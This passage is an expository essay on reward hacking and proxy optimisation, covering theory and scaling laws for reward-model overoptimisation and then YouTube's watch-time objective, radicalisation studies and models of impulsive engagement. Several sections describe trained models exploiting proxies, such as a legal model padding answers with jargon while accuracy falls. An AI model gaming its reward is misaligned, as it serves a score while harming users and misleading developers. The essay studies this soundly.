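Even that proxy fails if the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans only the attic, it scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, it scores on average 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward.

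Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. This is because randomising between the worst and best policies can produce any value in between. Suppose both functions give the worst policy 0 and the best policy 10, but a middling policy gets 4 on the true reward and 6 on the proxy. A coin toss between the best and worst policies gets an average of 5 on both. Switching from the coin toss to the middling policy then raises the proxy from 5 to 6 but lowers the true reward from 5 to 4.

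The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy. But if we consider only a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

The theorem shows how strict the definition is, but it provides little evidence of how often systems misbehave. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts any reversal, however small or unlikely. It even counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. No robot would discover how to do that by trying to wash dishes. The proofs also cover only finite environments and Markov rewards.

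*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to ordinary usage. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as normal human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy did. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times while people drive normally. But a system that controlled a few of the cars learned to block the slip roads, which sped up traffic on the motorway and left the cars behind the blockage waiting indefinitely.

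### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how a true score changes as a language model optimises a proxy. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

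They used two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score was:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

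The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed that it held up to $n = 60{,}000$.

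Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they could be optimised against for longer before the gold score fell. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, which occurs when answers move outside the range on which the proxy was trained. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial failure, in which a model manipulates the proxy, and warned that their formulas might stop holding once models could do so. The experiment also doesn't account for any difference between the gold model's labels and what people want.

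Later studies found similar curves elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the true score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent.

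The biggest advance concerns data. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one:

$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer permits. The smaller of $\log M$ and $K$ sets the limit, so without more data, extra optimisation eventually achieves nothing. More data helps very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 per cent.

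Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when the labels were noise-free. A plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well in several tests, so the square root is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. They have not yet tested the rule with human judges or by training a policy.

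*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes theoretical work in which the true reward can rise steadily, fall from the outset, or fall and then recover as a system optimises a proxy. The pattern depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour it favours. A proxy that overestimates the reward for every output by the same amount does no damage, because it still ranks the outputs correctly.

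*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an unusually early decline in a model trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its proxy reward rose while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The KL divergence at that point was still below 0.01. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few questions, but the full run leaves little doubt that accuracy fell. On 320 test questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered wrongly. Its answers had grown longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

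### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to stop early. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping sooner. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy keeps rising after the true score has peaked. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$, where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. But nobody knows $p$ for a real system, and the legal model shows that a small KL divergence does not prove that a system is safe.

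The alternative is to measure the true objective directly on a small sample. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) does this, using a few examples with known true rewards to decide how strongly to optimise. A video site could regularly ask some viewers whether their time was well spent. It would have to run the survey, and it would give up any improvement still available when it stopped optimising.

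A designer can also keep the system close to a policy that already works. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, and $r$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward. $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures distance from the base policy, and grows much faster than KL divergence when a system does things the base policy very rarely did. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy has gained 2 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the true reward has risen by at least 1 standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 16, the lower bound is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen.

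A KL penalty normally compares a policy's choices in each situation with those of the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often the system ends up in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time made choices that looked almost identical to the base policy's, but over time it took patients far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the true reward in four of their tests, where higher is better:

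| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Diabetes care (thousands) | Pandemic control | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and choices | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | not tested |

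The $\chi^2$ penalty prevented reward hacking in all four settings. In traffic and diabetes care, it achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. In pandemic control it achieved only about 11 per cent, which shows how much improvement caution can give up when the best policy is very different from the current one. These results are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer could not observe directly.

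The remaining defence is to update the proxy as the system changes. Fresh human judgements can correct errors the system has begun to exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The paper proposes a reward model that adapts continually as the policy changes.

If a developer retrains the reward model over $k$ equal rounds, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and the extra rounds do not reduce regressional failure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

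Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how updating the proxy could work in the recommender example. Revenue and engagement quality start so low that raising them reduces diversity only slightly, and rewarding them helps. Once all four attributes reach 5, the designer should stop because no further trade is worthwhile. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a designer who keeps rewarding whatever matters most at the margin gets steady improvement, as long as the system changes slowly between updates and doesn't waste resources. But the designer has to know the current levels of diversity and well-being, and if those were easy to measure, they would probably have been in the proxy already.

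Forbidding any change to the omitted attributes would be safer, but in this example it would block all progress, because the total of the other two attributes cannot rise while diversity and well-being are fixed at 7.

### When proxies work

Everybody relies on proxies, such as exams in schools and sales counts in shops, and most of them work tolerably well. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, accepts that metrics are useful but says that some kinds of distortion are unavoidable. A video site without proxies would have to show videos at random, which would serve its viewers worse than a moderately optimised feed.

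The evidence supports much of this. In Gao's experiments the true score rose before it fell, and in the recommender example optimising an incomplete proxy raised utility from 16 to 20. When a proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, more optimisation keeps helping indefinitely. Skalse and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that developers, with some care, had usually been able to avoid reward hacking.

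Whether to abandon a proxy depends more on how hard the system optimises for it, and whether anyone would notice if the proxy stopped tracking the goal, than on whether a better measure exists. An exam measures learning better when teachers don't know the questions in advance. A large video recommender is in a more difficult position because it selects a few videos from an enormous catalogue, millions of creators can study what it rewards, and every minute spent watching leaves the viewer less time for other things.

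A platform can test for this problem by surveying viewers about videos at each level of predicted watch time, including the very top. If the videos with the highest predicted watch time are also the ones people are most glad to have seen, the proxy still works there. If satisfaction levels off or drops among the top one per cent, the platform has pushed the proxy too far, even if predicted watch time and satisfaction are strongly correlated across the whole catalogue.

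## What happened when YouTube made watch time its goal?

YouTube published no survey of that kind when it adopted watch time as its goal in 2012. It was trying to replace an earlier proxy, the number of views, which had begun to fail.

In an August 2012 blog post, "Why We Focus on Watch Time", YouTube explained that its suggestions had favoured videos that attracted clicks, whether or not anyone kept watching. Creators could therefore gain views with misleading thumbnails, the small still images that advertise videos. YouTube had changed its suggestions that March to favour watch time, and it did the same for search results later in the year. After the change, a click followed by a quick exit counted for very little.

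In September 2011 Cristos Goodrow, who had come to YouTube from Google's product search, emailed its leaders to propose making watch time the goal. According to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, which retells the story from a book by the investor John Doerr, the email began "All other things being equal". That qualification soon disappeared. In autumn 2012 Salar Kamangar, then chief executive, and his deputies set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, or about 20 per cent of the time people spend watching television (Efrati, *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*). People were then watching a little over 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day.

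A single target was easier to follow than the thirty or forty objectives YouTube's teams had been writing for every ten people. MediaPost's *How YouTube's Big Goal Backfired* recounts that Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, thought "such a clear and measurable objective would energize people". YouTube reached the billion hours in 2016, according to Google's *You know what's cool?* (2017).

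YouTube now measured success by watch time in its ranking, its experiments and its long-term plan. The drawback was that if watch time stopped being a good proxy, all three would still show success. Had they used different measures, a disagreement between them might have revealed the problem.

### Did more watching mean happier viewers?

YouTube's main argument in 2012 was that if people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". It added that creators would get more engaged audiences and that there would be more opportunities for revenue.

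Watch time is reasonable evidence of whether someone liked a particular video. Somebody who abandons a video after ten seconds probably didn't like it, and a view count doesn't reflect this. Total watch time after a change in the ranking is much weaker evidence that viewers are satisfied. YouTube reported "less clicking, more watching", but a system that selects videos for watch time should increase it whether viewers are happier or merely find it harder to stop.

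By 2017 the inference that watch time reflected enjoyment had more or less become an assumption. In *You know what's cool?*, Goodrow wrote that the billion-hour milestone "represents the enjoyment" of YouTube's videos.

### How watch time entered the model

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system with two neural networks, one to find candidate videos and one to rank them. The second network estimated how many minutes the viewer would watch each candidate if the site showed it. The actual watch time is usually zero, because most people don't click.

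YouTube used a modified logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the probability $p$ of a yes-or-no event, here a click, using the odds, $p/(1-p)$. In training, each impression (one showing of one video to one person) counts once. In YouTube's version, an impression without a click still counts once, but one with a click counts once for every minute the viewer watched, so a click that led to ten minutes of viewing has the weight of ten ordinary clicks.

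Take a group of $N$ impressions that the model cannot tell apart. Viewers clicked on $k$ of them and watched for $T_1, \dots, T_k$ minutes. The model's loss for this group is

$$L(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i \log p \;-\; (N-k)\log(1-p)$$

Training looks for the $p$ that makes the loss smallest, which is where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i}{N-k}$$

The odds are now total minutes divided by the number of impressions without a click. With 1,000 impressions, 20 clicks and 100 minutes of viewing, the odds are 100/980, or about 0.102, and the true average is 100/1,000, or 0.1 minutes per impression. Because the two figures are so close, a model built to predict clicks can now predict watch time fairly well.

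The estimate is 2 per cent too high because the denominator leaves out the 20 clicked impressions. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) show in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* that, in general, the odds equal the true average divided by one minus the click rate. They put YouTube's click rate at around 1 per cent, which would make the error trivial. But according to Google's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*, half of all channels and videos have click rates between 2 and 10 per cent, and a 10 per cent rate makes the estimate 11 per cent too high.

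This leaves a slight preference for clicks. If a second video gets 100 clicks and only 95 minutes from its 1,000 impressions, its odds are 95/900, or 0.106, so it ranks above the first video even though people watch it less. This matters only when two videos are close in watch time.

### Why long videos gained

Weighting videos by minutes watched causes a larger distortion, because it favours long videos. Someone who gives up halfway through a 40-minute documentary has watched for 20 minutes, while someone who plays a 3-minute song to the end has watched for 3. The documentary gets nearly seven times the weight in training, although the song may have been what the second person wanted.

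Zhan and colleagues studied this duration bias at Kuaishou. In a sample of more than 20 billion viewings, watch time rose with the length of the video. Over 11 months, the app's impressions shifted gradually towards longer videos. The researchers blame the goal of maximising watch time, and warn of a feedback loop in which the more often the app shows long videos, the more they dominate the data for the next round of training. The company kept the absolute numbers confidential, so outsiders can't judge how big the shift was. YouTube's shift may have been a different size, since Kuaishou plays one video at a time on a full screen.

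Their correction sorts videos into groups of similar length and predicts how a viewer's watch time would rank within the group, for example at the 80th percentile. It then converts this rank back into minutes. In a 24-hour live test with more than 15 million people in each arm, the correction raised total watch time by 0.746 per cent over a model that predicted minutes directly. A typical improvement at the company is about 0.1 per cent.

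The same test is also relevant to YouTube's 2012 inference. Watch time rose, but likes, follows, shares and comments showed no statistically significant change. If extra watching reliably came from happier viewers, one would expect some sign of it in at least one of the four. This is weak evidence, though, because the margins of error for shares and comments were wider than 0.746 per cent and one day is a short time.

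The correction also does not change the objective. It converts the ranks back into minutes before sorting the videos, so a long video that keeps people watching still ranks above a short one that delights them. Kuaishou's engineers continue to work this way. In *DADF*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call watch time "a central continuous target" for short-video recommenders. They judged their improved predictor partly by time spent per device, which rose by 0.2 to 0.65 per cent in three live tests.

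### From the next video to the whole session

YouTube said in 2012 that it wanted its suggestions to increase the time people spent watching, both on the next video and on "successive views". The weighted regression does not account for those later views, because it credits a video only with the minutes people spend watching it. In 2019 Ie and colleagues published SlateQ, a reinforcement learning method that also counts later engagement.

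The difficulty is the number of possible pages. With 100 candidates and room for five, there are more than 75 million different slates, far too many to learn a value for each. SlateQ breaks the value of a slate into the values of its items:

$$Q(s, A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s, A)\,\bar{Q}(s, i)$$

$Q(s,A)$ is the long-term value of showing slate $A$ to a user in state $s$, and $P(i \mid s, A)$ is the chance that the user picks item $i$ from it. $\bar{Q}(s,i)$ is the expected return if they pick it. The system then has to learn only 100 values. The formula assumes that people choose at most one item from a slate and the items they pass over don't affect what they do next.

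Suppose a page offers only a lecture, and viewers are as likely to choose it as to leave. Those who choose it watch it for 6 minutes and then go on to other videos, for 30 minutes in all, so the page averages 15 minutes of viewing per visitor. Suppose the page then adds a prank clip that is three times as appealing as the lecture, and those who choose it watch it for 8 minutes and leave after 10 minutes of viewing in all. Three-fifths of visitors will choose the clip, a fifth the lecture and a fifth neither, so the average falls to 6 + 6 = 12 minutes. SlateQ would leave out the clip. A system that counted only the first video would include it, because average viewing of the first video rises from 3 minutes to 6.

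Ie and colleagues tested a simplified version on YouTube's homepage. It learns the long-term value of the existing recommendations and then improves on them by a single step. They reported significantly more engagement than from the short-sighted system it replaced. The test therefore showed that looking ahead obtains more of the reward, but it could not show whether the longer sessions were good for anyone, because engagement was both the reward and the measure of success.

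### How creators responded

Creators began adjusting within months, and by August 2012 some had shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that they were mistaken, because it was rewarding a video's contribution to the whole viewing session, and a comedy sketch that drags on loses its audience. This was fair advice about padding, but if duration bias worked on YouTube as it did on Kuaishou, creators who could hold an audience for longer were right to make longer videos.

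Creators also read the research. Five months after Google's engineers presented their 2016 paper, Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) used it to work out for creators how the ranking behaved.

Clickbait remained profitable after YouTube made watch time its goal. A thumbnail that triples the clicks and halves the minutes per click still raises a video's expected watch time by half. YouTube began giving creators data on click rates in 2018, and Linus Wilson found in *Clickbait Works!* that the click rate was by far the best predictor of how many views a new video would get. Part of that link is arithmetic, since views from recommendations are impressions multiplied by the click rate, but it is also what one would expect from a ranking by expected watch time.

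### "Quality watch time"

In April 2019, Bergen and Shaw reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that YouTube had introduced two internal metrics over the previous two years. One measured all the time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones. According to people familiar with the plans, both metrics affected recommendations, search results, advertising and payments to creators. YouTube had not yet decided how to define quality.

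A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. She would not say whether YouTube had stopped using watch time.

Asking viewers what they think of a video fixes one fault in watch time, but it still doesn't measure harm to anyone else. People who choose extremist videos tend to approve of them. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, pointed to Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Ratings can also be misleadingly low, as when crowds of viewers hit "dislike" on YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest its policies.

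YouTube now says that no single metric determines how well a video does. In a statement of 1 September 2026, summarised in OutlierKit's *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most* (2026), it listed click rate, watch time, likes, dislikes, comments and surveys, and said their weights vary by person and device.

### Did the recommendations lead people to extreme videos?

The most serious charge against YouTube's recommender is that it radicalised people. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in 2018 that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". The supposed mechanism is that extreme videos hold attention better than moderate ones, so a system built to maximise watch time will recommend something slightly more extreme each time.

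The results of any test of this depend on when it was run, because YouTube kept changing the objective. Watch time was the declared goal from 2012, and YouTube added satisfaction in 2016. In 2019 it began to limit recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. It claimed that this halved the watch time they got from recommendations. If so, recommendations had supplied a good deal of these videos' watch time until then.

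Two studies cover the system before that last change. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) found that people could reach "alt-right" (white nationalist) channels through recommendations even without personalisation. A later paper, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), reports that about 5 per cent of the paths from moderate channels in the 2019 study's simulations ended at extreme ones. The 2019 study also tracked commenters over time and found that many moved from milder channels to more extreme ones. This is the best evidence that radicalisation happened on YouTube, but it is much weaker evidence that the recommender was responsible, because comments don't show how somebody came to a video.

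In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues analysed the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. For almost all of that period, YouTube optimised for a mixture of watch time and satisfaction. Far-right videos grew from 0.17 to 0.30 per cent of viewing time, while the number of people who mainly watched them fell slightly. "Anti-woke" channels, which define themselves by opposing progressive movements, grew faster, from 0.31 to 1.02 per cent. But viewing did not drift towards the extremes within a single session, and people who watched far-right videos also visited far-right websites. Though the percentages are small, about 335,000 Americans watched some far-right content in an average month. The records don't show what YouTube recommended, so the study can't rule out that recommendations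 influenced some viewers.

The other evidence comes from after 2019, when the system was also suppressing borderline videos. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, recorded both what people watched and what YouTube recommended. Their 1,181 American volunteers installed a browser extension between July and December 2020. The researchers defined a "rabbit hole" by four conditions and applied them one after another:

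| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Most of the audience had already chosen these channels. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 per cent of views of extremist videos, and 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on them. Viewers had also tended to score high on hostility towards women and racial resentment in a survey two years earlier. The category of "alternative" channels is broad, though, and Joe Rogan's channel alone accounted for more than a fifth of its viewing time.

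Chen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, and say YouTube may have radicalised the most susceptible people before 2019. By 2020 those people would appear in the data as loyal subscribers. Of the objections to the browsing studies, this one seems to me the hardest to answer.

Automated accounts can help separate the recommender's effect from users' choices. For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 such accounts by playing each one 100 political videos of a particular leaning, for 30 seconds each. The accounts then followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for 20 steps. The first video on the homepage was very right-wing 65.5 per cent of the time for accounts trained on very right-wing videos, and very left-wing 58 per cent of the time for accounts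 trained on very left-wing videos.

Suggestions to the right-wing accounts barely became more extreme, with the average moving from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). The share of suggestions from conspiracy, extremist and other problematic channels rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, and 36 per cent of accounts received at least one. The 2022 preprint described "increasingly radical content", but the published version found no meaningful rise in extremity. The accounts accepted every suggestion, unlike human users.

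Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) added a comparison with real people in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. In early 2023 they had four bots watch the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One bot then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the others picked from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. Across 125 histories, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people did. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. When a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions beside the player disappeared within 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90.

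These two results are compatible. Suppose someone would choose right-wing videos 90 per cent of the time without recommendations, and 65 per cent of YouTube's suggestions to them are right-wing. Haroon and colleagues would record a strong lean towards the user's politics, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues would record a moderating influence. However, the bot experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues treats what a person actually watches as their own preference. If years of recommendations had helped to form that preference, the experiment would count their effect as the person's own choice.

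Researchers also disagree about which political side the system favours. Haroon and colleagues saw signs of a right-wing bias, while *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, a study using 360 logged-in bots, reached the opposite conclusion. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found that brief exposure to slanted recommendations did little to change people's minds, but its experiments don't show what years of exposure would do.

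Viewers do have some control over what the system shows them. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) had automated accounts watch 40 videos on one topic in August 2022. The topic then took up more of the homepage, but never more than half. Clicking "Not interested" removed 88 per cent of those recommendations on average, yet 44 per cent of the YouTube users they surveyed did not know the button existed.

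The evidence is against the idea that YouTube's system has routinely pulled ordinary viewers towards extremism since 2019, although it does show extremist videos to people who already watch them. The case against watch time as the sole declared goal is harder to settle, because neither browsing study covers 2012 to 2015, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot rebuild the old system to test it. YouTube's own records from those years would be the best remaining evidence.

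## Why do people engage with things they do not value?

YouTube's inference that people who watch more are happier relies on revealed preference, the idea that people's behaviour shows what they want. Economists use it to work out shoppers' tastes from their purchases, and platforms use it whenever they count a click or a minute of viewing as evidence of value. The alternative is stated preference, what people say they want when asked.

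### The case for trusting behaviour

Behaviour has some advantages over surveys as evidence of what people want. Watching a video takes time that the viewer could have spent on something else, which is a reason to choose carefully. Survey respondents can exaggerate their taste for documentaries while giving up almost nothing, which economists call "cheap talk". Surveys also produce far less data, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan acknowledge in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). There is also a moral argument for relying on behaviour. If an adult spends the evening on prank videos, a company that decides they would really have preferred a lecture is overruling their choice, and it isn't obvious why anyone should trust its judgement over theirs.

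People say one thing and do another. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) cites a study of the DVD rental service Quickflix, whose customers queued films in one order and watched them in another. One of the three researchers similarly ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. A defender of revealed preference can easily explain this as the difference between wanting to watch the film and wanting to be the sort of person who watches it.

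Anwar and colleagues also cite research on smokers who signed contracts to help them quit, with their own money at stake. Risking money made signing more than a stated intention, yet the smokers signed to stop themselves from choosing to smoke later. When someone's choices conflict like this, behaviour alone doesn't show which one reflects what they value.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

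Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad.

A simplified version of their model shows how engagement and value can move in opposite directions. Suppose a viewer continues after each item with a fixed probability $c$, and each item has an average net value $v$, meaning its value minus what the viewer would have gained by doing something else. The viewer then gets through $1/(1-c)$ items on average, with a total value of

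$$\frac{v}{1-c}$$

A viewer who gets a net value of 0.5 from each item and has a 0.5 chance of continuing after each one watches 2 items on average, for a total value of 1.0. If the net value falls to 0.05 per item and the chance of continuing rises to 0.9, the viewer watches 10 items on average, for a total value of 0.5. Engagement rises fivefold, while the total value to the viewer halves.

The full model explains why people continue by dividing the viewer into an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the viewer moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app at all, given the risk of getting stuck there.

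After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability $q$. While the interest lasts, an item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average. Once it ends, further items are worth nothing, and each one costs $W$, the value of whatever else the viewer could be doing. If the viewer visits at all, the expected number of items $T$ and the expected net value $S$ are:

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

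In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the part after the reflective self would have stopped. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content.

If $W = 1$, $\bar{v} = 3$ and $q = 0.5$, the reflective self wants 2 items on average, each with a net value of 2. The table shows what happens as a platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else:

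| Moreishness ($p$) | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | the viewer stops visiting | – |

In the platform's data, sessions get steadily longer until the viewer suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

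The platform cannot tell from session length which kind of change it has made. With no moreishness, raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.75 would lengthen the average visit from 2 items to 4 and double its value from 4 to 8. Raising $p$ from zero to two-thirds instead would also lengthen the visit from 2 items to 4, but would cut its value from 4 to 2. The platform in this model cares only about its users' happiness, so the mistake doesn't depend on advertising revenue or greed.

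Moreishness isn't always bad, because whatever makes a video hard to leave may also make it more enjoyable. Suppose that $\bar{v} = 3 + 2p$, so that it rises with moreishness from 3 to as much as 5. The value of a visit then climbs from 4 to a peak of 5 at $p = 0.5$ before falling, while engagement keeps rising until $p$ is about 0.88.

Engagement can also be a poor measure of value when nobody is acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may hold people's interest for an hour when one short video would have answered their question. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in their model, whenever the most engaging content isn't the most valuable, it is either more moreish than the most valuable content or holds people's interest longer while giving them less per item. If no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising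 value.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could test how moreish its content is by suggesting a break. Viewers who are still interested will carry on, while those staying on impulse get a chance to leave. Autoplay does the reverse, so if turning it on raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. The model alone can't determine how large $p$ is on any real platform. Estimating it takes field data on self-control.

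Training on behaviour may also favour impulsive reactions if they are easier to predict. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that they are, because they are more frequent and consistent than considered judgements. A model that can't predict who will find a lecture worthwhile will give everyone a middling estimate, but it may give a particular person a high probability of clicking on a shocking clip, and the clip would then rank higher for that person. The paper reports no experiment of its own, so the size of this effect is unknown.

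### Temptation and the alternatives

Anwar and colleagues' model is about which item people choose, where Kleinberg's is about how long they stay. Each item has two values for a given user. Enrichment, $u$, is what the user really gains from it, and temptation, $v$, is its immediate appeal. The user picks whichever option has the highest choice score:

$$\lambda u + (1 - \lambda)v$$

Here $\lambda$ (lambda) is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the user gives to enrichment. The options always include something outside the platform, such as another app, work or sleep.

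Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.25 and the platform can recommend a lecture ($u = 8$, $v = 2$), a popular science show ($u = 5$, $v = 5$) or a cat video ($u = 2$, $v = 9$). On some evenings the user's alternative is scrolling through another app ($u = 1$, $v = 5$, for a choice score of 4). On others it is revising for an exam ($u = 9$, $v = 3$, for a choice score of 4.5).

| Recommendation | Choice score | Enrichment if the alternative is scrolling | Enrichment if the alternative is revision |
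|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 3.5 | 1 (the user scrolls) | 9 (the user revises) |
| Popular science | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat video | 7.25 | 2 | 2 |

Recommending the lecture, the most enriching item, fails when the user's alternative is scrolling, because the user will scroll instead of watching it. It is the best recommendation when the alternative is revision, because the user will skip it and revise. If the platform doesn't know which alternative the user has, it should recommend the science show when scrolling is more likely and the lecture when revision is more likely. Anwar and colleagues prove that this kind of rule, choosing the item with the highest expected enrichment one round at a time, is the best policy for a platform that knows everything except which alternative is available.

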